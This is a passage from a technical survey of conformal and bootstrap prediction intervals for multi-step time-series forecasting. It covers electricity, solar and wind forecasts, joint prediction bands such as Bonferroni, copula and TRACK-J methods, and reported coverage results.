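|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCP | 90.5% | 58.1 | 118.2 | 89.1 |
| AcMCP | 88.9% | 56.4 | 121.4 | 90.2 |
| PID | 89.0% | 44.8 | 147.3 | 94.5 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 89.9% | 58.0 | 128.9 | 94.7 |
| MSCP, recent errors weighted more | 90.5% | 57.8 | 132.4 | 96.6 |

MSCP again had the best overall score, although AcMCP's intervals were 11% narrower on average. AcMCP's misses worsened its score more than its narrower intervals improved it.

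The PID method had by far the best score at 15 minutes and the worst at 60. Its scorecaster was a naive forecast, which predicts that the next error will equal the last known one. At 15 minutes, the last known error is the error in forecasting the current price, and errors evidently persist from one quarter-hour to the next. At 60 minutes, the last known error comes from a forecast made an hour ago and shares no shocks with the new one, so using it mostly adds variance. Each horizon has its own controller, so an operator could use the scorecaster for the first quarter-hour only.

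These results cover one region in one month, with the same settings at every horizon, and the differences at 15 minutes among the four methods other than PID are too small to mean much. Unlike in the sales benchmark, though, the forecasts came from an outside system that Wang and Girolimetto could not retrain, which is common when adding intervals to someone else's forecasts.

### A bootstrap ensemble for every horizon

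The methods above work with any forecasts. A forecaster can also use a bootstrap ensemble, as EnbPI does, by training a separate one for each horizon. Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026), in *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, built such a system for solar radiation and wind speed 1, 3, 6 and 12 hours ahead. They tested it on hourly data from 2020 to 2025 for Phoenix, De Bilt in the Netherlands, Cape Town and Seville.

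For each site, horizon and target, the system works like this:

1. Train seven boosted-tree models, each on its own bootstrap sample and with slightly different settings, to predict the value $h$ hours ahead directly.
2. Average their forecasts, and use the standard deviation of the seven as a measure of how uncertain this particular forecast is.
3. On later data that the models haven't seen, divide each error by that standard deviation.
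4. Take separate quantiles of these scaled errors for outcomes above and below the forecast. For solar radiation, do this separately for each hour of the day, and for wind, separately for low, medium and high disagreement among the models.
5. Multiply the quantiles by the new forecast's standard deviation and by one overall factor, chosen so that the intervals cover 96% of the calibration data.

The system holds back calibration data, whereas EnbPI uses out-of-bag errors. This leaves less data for training but avoids leakage from neighbouring hours, and the calibration errors come from the same horizon as the forecast. The system needs 56 models per site, which takes little compute with boosted trees.

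The table compares average interval scores, at a 95% coverage target, for the full system and two simpler alternatives. The first uses the same ensemble with plain split conformal intervals at each horizon. The second is the best-scoring of six ordinary models at each horizon, also with split conformal intervals.

| Target and horizon | Full system | Ensemble, plain intervals | Best ordinary model |
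|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, 1 hour | 164.9 | 232.7 | 253.7 |
| Solar, 6 hours | 380.7 | 460.1 | 501.4 |
| Solar, 12 hours | 452.7 | 506.1 | 539.8 |
| Wind, 1 hour | 2.54 | 2.84 | 4.0 |
| Wind, 6 hours | 8.33 | 8.40 | 8.8 |
| Wind, 12 hours | 10.69 | 10.56 | 10.7 |

For solar radiation, letting the interval width vary with the circumstances improved the score by 29% at one hour ahead and 11% at 12 hours. For wind, nearly all of the gain came at one hour. At 12 hours, the ensemble with plain intervals did slightly better than the full system, and the best ordinary model was about as good.

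The gain over the ordinary models on solar radiation is probably overstated. The ordinary models' intervals covered only 90% to 92% of outcomes, which Gangwar and colleagues attribute to their fixed width. Another likely cause is that the calibration data included the night, when solar errors are close to zero, while the test counted only daylight. If half the hours are dark and the intervals never miss during them, 95% coverage overall means 90% coverage in daylight.

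Gangwar and colleagues also tested the steps one at a time. After steps 1 to 3, with separate quantiles for the two sides but no grouping or overall factor, solar coverage was 95.0% to 95.2%. They describe this as undercoverage, although it is on target. The solar scores at 6 and 12 hours were better than the full system's. For wind at those horizons, the same scaling made the scores 11% to 13% worse than those of plain intervals. Disagreement among the seven models measures uncertainty about the average outcome, but wind half a day ahead varies mostly for reasons that none of the models capture.

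The system calibrates once and doesn't update as outcomes arrive, and the comparison didn't include EnbPI or any other method that uses out-of-bag errors.

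## Covering the whole forecast path at once (from 2015)

Calibrating each horizon separately does not ensure that all the intervals hold at once. For twelve hourly 90% intervals, the probability is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, if misses are independent, and usually higher because misses cluster within a day. (In principle it can be zero, because twelve miss rates of 10% add up to more than 100%, which leaves room for a miss on every occasion.)

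An operator who needs the whole half-day to stay inside the limits wants a joint prediction region, a set of paths that contains the whole future path with a stated probability. The most practical form is a band, which has one interval per hour, each wider than the separate interval for that hour.

### A bootstrap band from one series

Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, widen the interval at every horizon by the same multiplier and find that multiplier by simulation. For a 90% band, the method works like this:

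1. Fit the model, forecast horizons 1 to $H$, and calculate a standard error for each forecast from the usual variance formula.
2. As in the residual bootstrap with refitting, simulate an artificial record and an artificial future. Use the refitted model to forecast that future.
3. Divide the error at each horizon by the refitted model's standard error for that horizon. Ignoring signs, keep the largest of the $H$ results.
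4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times, and find the value that 90% of these maxima don't exceed.
5. Multiply the standard errors from step 1 by that value, and add and subtract the results from the forecasts.

For a three-hour forecast from the autoregression with $\phi=0.9$, the standard errors are 1, 1.35 and 1.57. If the errors on one simulated path are 1.2, −2.0 and 0.9, the scaled errors are 1.2, 1.48 and 0.57, and step 3 keeps the largest, 1.48. If 90% of the maxima are at most 2.0, the band is ±2.0, ±2.7 and ±3.1 around the forecasts, whereas separate intervals would be ±1.6, ±2.2 and ±2.6.

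The standard errors in step 1 are slightly too small because the formula treats the estimated coefficients as exact. The standard errors in step 3 are too small for the same reason, which makes the multiplier larger and roughly corrects for the problem in step 1. This correction works only if the forecaster refits the model in step 2.

Using one multiplier also gives each hour about the same chance of a miss. Joint coverage alone doesn't ensure that, because a 90% interval for the first hour and infinite intervals for the other eleven would contain the whole path 90% of the time.

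Wolf and Wunderli tested the band on simulated series of 400 observations with normal shocks. The forecasting model was always an autoregression, with the number of lags chosen from the data. The table gives the percentage of future paths that stayed entirely inside the limits, and how much wider the band was on average than the separate intervals.

| True process | Separate 90% intervals, 12 steps | Separate 90% intervals, 24 steps | Band, 12 steps | Band, 24 steps | Extra width of band, 12 steps |
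|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, coefficients 1.75 and −0.85 | 64.0% | 47.2% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 38% |
| Autoregression, coefficients 1.25 and −0.75 | 46.7% | 25.0% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 54% |
| Autoregression, coefficients −0.7 and −0.2 | 37.3% | 14.6% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 56% |
| Moving average, coefficient 0.5 | 29.9% | 9.9% | 89.9% | 89.1% | 57% |

In the moving-average series a shock lasts only one extra step, so misses are nearly independent and separate intervals do almost as badly as the 28% calculation suggests. In the first series errors persist for longer, so separate intervals more often contain the whole path and the band needs less extra width.

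With 100 observations, the band's coverage for these four processes was between 87.5% and 90.5%. It was also close to 90% for a series that switches between two regimes, which no autoregression describes correctly. In theory, coverage is guaranteed to approach 90% as the number of observations grows, but only if the simulated errors come to resemble the real ones.

Earlier methods did worse. One assumed normal forecast errors and covered 29.1% of paths for the moving-average series at 24 steps. Another covered 83.3% by simulating many future paths, discarding the 10% furthest from the forecast and drawing an envelope around the rest.

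Someone forecasting 24 months ahead may accept one month outside the band. In that case, step 3 can keep the second or third largest scaled error instead of the largest, so the band allows one or two misses. For the series with coefficients 1.25 and −0.75, the average width 12 steps ahead falls from 9.4 to 8.1 with one miss allowed and to 6.9 with two, compared with 6.1 for separate intervals.

Wolf and Wunderli also forecast US economic growth over the next 12 quarters from 126 successive origins, using 120 quarters of data each time. Separate intervals for each quarter contained the whole path 64.3% of the time, and the band contained it 89.7% of the time. But neighbouring paths share most of their quarters, so the 126 tests cover only about eleven non-overlapping three-year stretches.

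### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction is a much simpler way to build a band. It widens each interval until the chances of a miss add up to no more than 10%. For twelve hours, each interval gets a miss rate of $0.1/12$, or 0.83%, so its nominal coverage is 99.2%. It works whatever the dependence between hours, because the probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

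With normal errors, the multiplier rises from 1.64 to about 2.64, which makes each interval 60% wider. If the errors at different hours are independent, almost all of the extra width is needed, since the exact multiplier is 2.62. Less is needed when the errors are dependent. If the intervals always held or failed together, 1.64 would be enough, and the corrected band would cover 99.2% of paths. English (2024) notes more generally that the correction becomes overly conservative as the horizon grows, especially when the time steps are dependent.

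*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) combined the correction with split conformal prediction. Using data made up of many separate series, such as one per patient, they trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one step at a time, to forecast all $H$ future values in one pass. Each of $m$ held-out series supplies one absolute error per horizon, and the band's half-width at each horizon is the $\lceil(m+1)(1-\alpha/H)\rceil$-th smallest of the errors at that horizon. If the series are exchangeable, the band contains the whole path of a new series with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

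The method needs at least 119 calibration series to produce a finite 90% band over 12 hours and at least 239 over 24 hours, compared with nine for ordinary split conformal prediction.

Stankevičiūtė and colleagues tested the method on three medical data sets:

| Data | Horizon | Joint coverage if misses were independent | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 2 days | 81% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
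| Brain activity (EEG) | 10 steps | 35% | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| COVID-19 cases by UK district | 50 days | 0.5% | 55.5% | 89.7% |

The uncorrected intervals covered far more paths than they would if forecast errors at different horizons were independent, and the corrected intervals covered more than the targeted 90% of paths on the first two data sets. Both results would be expected if the errors are dependent.

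The guarantee doesn't apply to the COVID-19 result, because the test used 100 calibration series and a 50-day band needs 499. With 100, the formula requires the 101st smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the intervals should have been infinite. The reported widths are finite, so the software probably used the largest error instead. That guarantees joint coverage of only about 50%, and the 89.7% is due more to how strongly errors on different days are related.

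### Using the dependence to narrow the band

Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, estimate how strongly the errors move together and widen the band only as much as necessary. A copula describes how several quantities depend on each other, separately from the size of each. Here it gives the probability that the error at hour 1 is below its 97% quantile, the error at hour 2 is below its 95% quantile, and so on for all hours at once. If the errors are independent, this probability is the product of the percentages.

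Their method, CopulaCPTS, also needs many separate series. It splits the calibration series into two sets:

1. In the first set, collect the absolute errors at each horizon.
2. For each series in the second set, convert each error to a level, the fraction of first-set errors at that horizon that are smaller.
3. Search for one limiting level per horizon, with as small a sum as possible, such that enough series in the second set stay below all the limits. With 19 series and a 90% target, 18 must do so.
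4. Convert the limits back to error sizes with the first set, and add and subtract them from the forecasts.

For the most persistent series in the table of bootstrap bands, a limit of about 98%, rather than Bonferroni's 99.2%, would be enough at each of the 12 horizons.

The table compares the method with the Bonferroni band around the same forecasts, at a 90% target. Sizes are average areas of the regions, which are circles on a map for the vehicles.

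| Data | Bonferroni, joint coverage | Bonferroni, size | CopulaCPTS, joint coverage | CopulaCPTS, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated particles, low noise, 25 steps | 97.3% | 1.97 | 91.3% | 1.08 |
| Simulated particles, high noise, 25 steps | 94.5% | 5.80 | 90.6% | 5.27 |
| COVID-19 cases, 50 days | 95.4% | 610 | 90.5% | 409 |
| Vehicle paths, 30 steps | 98.8% | 397 | 90.2% | 127 |

The vehicle regions were two thirds smaller than the Bonferroni circles, which were wide enough to cover every lane of the road. On the particle data, the regions were 30% smaller than Bonferroni's at 20 steps and more than 50% smaller at 25.

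Sun and Yu state that any limits that pass the test in step 3 guarantee 90% joint coverage. This holds if the search uses the same level at every horizon, but can fail if the levels differ, because the search fits them to the second set. Suppose that set has only nine series, the horizon is 12 hours and the errors are independent. The band must then contain all nine series, so the smallest possible limits are the highest of the nine levels at each hour. A new error exceeds the highest of nine one time in ten, so all twelve limits hold only 28% of the time, no better than separate intervals. The effect should be small with more than 1,000 series in the second set, as in the simulated tests. The COVID-19 test had only 50, and coverage fell below 90% in one of its three runs.

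### One number per path

The forecaster can also use the dependence by reducing each path to a single number before calibrating. As in the bootstrap band, this number is the largest ratio of the error at a horizon to a typical error for that horizon, but the errors come from real calibration series instead of simulated ones. Split conformal prediction then applies to these numbers. If the typical errors come from separate data and the series are exchangeable, the guarantee is exact, and nine calibration series are enough for a finite 90% band, however long the horizon.

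*TRACE-CRC* (Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) builds on this score to forecast the state of a wireless channel 20 steps ahead. A base station uses such forecasts to aim its signal, and one bad step can spoil the transmission. On simulated channels, intervals calibrated separately at each step contained the whole path 71.0% of the time, against a 90% target. A version of adaptive conformal inference run separately at each step reached 74.4%, and TRACE-CRC reached 93.3%. TRACE-CRC also sorts paths into easier and harder groups. A final multiplier adds a safety margin, which probably explains why its coverage is above the target.

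### A joint region from one long series: TRACK-J

The grid operator has one record of demand and no collection of independent series. He and Yang designed TRACK-J, the multi-step version of TRACK, for this case. It also reduces each path to one number, but by averaging squared errors instead of taking the largest:

1. From each past origin, forecast all $H$ values and record the errors.
2. Divide each squared error by the average of the latest squared errors at the same horizon that were known at that origin.
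3. Average the $H$ results to get one score for the path.
4. Find the 90% quantile of the past scores, giving more weight to origins whose inputs resemble today's.
5. The region consists of every future path whose score is no higher than that quantile.

Step 2 keeps the long horizons, where errors are largest, from dominating the score. In the three-hour example, with recent typical errors of 1, 1.35 and 1.57, the errors 1.2, −2.0 and 0.9 give scaled squares of 1.44, 2.19 and 0.33, and the score is their average, 1.32. If the quantile is 2.1, the path is inside. A path that is off by 2.4 typical errors in one hour and exactly right in the other two scores 1.92 and is also inside, but one that is off by 1.5 typical errors in every hour scores 2.25 and is outside.

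The region is an ellipsoid rather than a band, because the limit for 3 a.m. depends on what happens at 1 and 2 a.m. It works well for checking whether a given path is plausible, but it is awkward to draw on a chart because the limits for each hour have to allow for perfect forecasts at all the others. For twelve independent normal errors, those limits are ±4.3 standard deviations at every hour, compared with ±2.6 for a band.

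He and Yang compared TRACK-J with a Bonferroni method on hourly output from a Texas wind farm and hourly bicycle rentals in Washington. The size in the table is the $H$th root of the region's volume, which for a band is the geometric mean of its widths.

| Data and horizon | TRACK-J, joint coverage | TRACK-J, size | Bonferroni, joint coverage | Bonferroni, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 3 hours | 90.0% | 127 | 96.5% | 152 |
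| Wind, 10 hours | 90.4% | 205 | 97.8% | 235 |
| Bicycles, 3 hours | 90.2% | 2.35 | 92.3% | 2.65 |
| Bicycles, 10 hours | 89.5% | 3.93 | 90.8% | 3.99 |

TRACK-J's coverage is closer to the target in all four tests, and its regions are smaller. The size comparison overstates its advantage, though. For ten independent normal errors of known size, an ellipsoid with 90% coverage is 15% smaller by this measure than a Bonferroni band because of its shape alone. For wind at ten hours, TRACK-J's regions were 13% smaller.

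The weighting in step 4 helps when the spread depends on the inputs. In one such simulation with a three-step horizon, the Bonferroni method covered 82.4% of paths where the noise was greatest, and TRACK-J covered 89.6%. But if few past origins resemble today's, one extreme score can set the quantile. In a harder simulation with the same horizon, TRACK-J's regions had a median size of 32 and a mean of 113.

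Like TRACK, TRACK-J assumes a stationary series. Its coverage approaches 90% only as the series gets longer, and does so more slowly at long horizons because the scores of neighbouring forecast origins overlap.

### One series or many

In the survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, Sun (2022) sorts conformal methods by the data they need. EnbPI and adaptive conformal inference work on a single series, but their coverage is only approximate. The Bonferroni and copula methods need many independent series, but Sun lists them as having exact guarantees. Among joint methods, the bootstrap band and TRACK-J work on a single series.

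An operator could cut one record into days and treat each day as a series. A year gives 365 series, enough for a 24-hour Bonferroni band. But successive days are not exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies. The band may still work about as well as the separate intervals from past errors do.

The guarantee for exchangeable series is also narrower than it may seem. In the COVID-19 tests, some UK districts were used for calibration and others were forecast over the same dates. At best, the guarantee covers another district during that wave, and it doesn't extend to the same districts during the next wave.

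A bootstrap ensemble that forecasts the whole day in one pass could also produce a band from a single record. If the bootstrap leaves out long blocks, the forecaster can scale the out-of-bag errors for each left-out day, keep each day's largest, and take a quantile of these maxima. The out-of-bag errors would have the same weaknesses as EnbPI's.

### When a band is worth its width

An operator needs a band when a single miss would spoil the plan, such as a schedule that has to be fixed at midnight for power stations that can't change their output before noon. A band also suits monitoring. If the operator calls in extra staff whenever demand leaves the limits, separate intervals with independent misses would trigger a call on 72% of ordinary half-days, compared with 10% for a 90% band.

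If high demand is the only danger, the band can leave out its lower limits. Wolf and Wunderli give a one-sided version of their method, which suits questions such as how high inflation might rise over the next year. Its upper limits are lower than those of a two-sided band because the entire 10% miss rate goes to one side.

Separate intervals are enough when each hour has its own decision and its own cost. If the operator buys reserve power hour by hour, a shortfall at 3 a.m. doesn't make the 4 a.m. purchase any worse. With a Bonferroni band, the operator would buy about 60% more reserve for every hour.

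Neither separate hourly intervals nor a band for the whole path gives the right range for a total or a peak. Suppose the operator wants a 90% interval for the energy used over twelve hours, and the hourly errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt. The correct interval is ±5.7 gigawatt-hours around the forecast total. Adding up the limits of the separate 90% hourly intervals gives ±19.7, and adding up the limits of a 90% band gives ±31.4. The operator should calculate the total along each simulated path, or record past errors in the total, and take quantiles of those.
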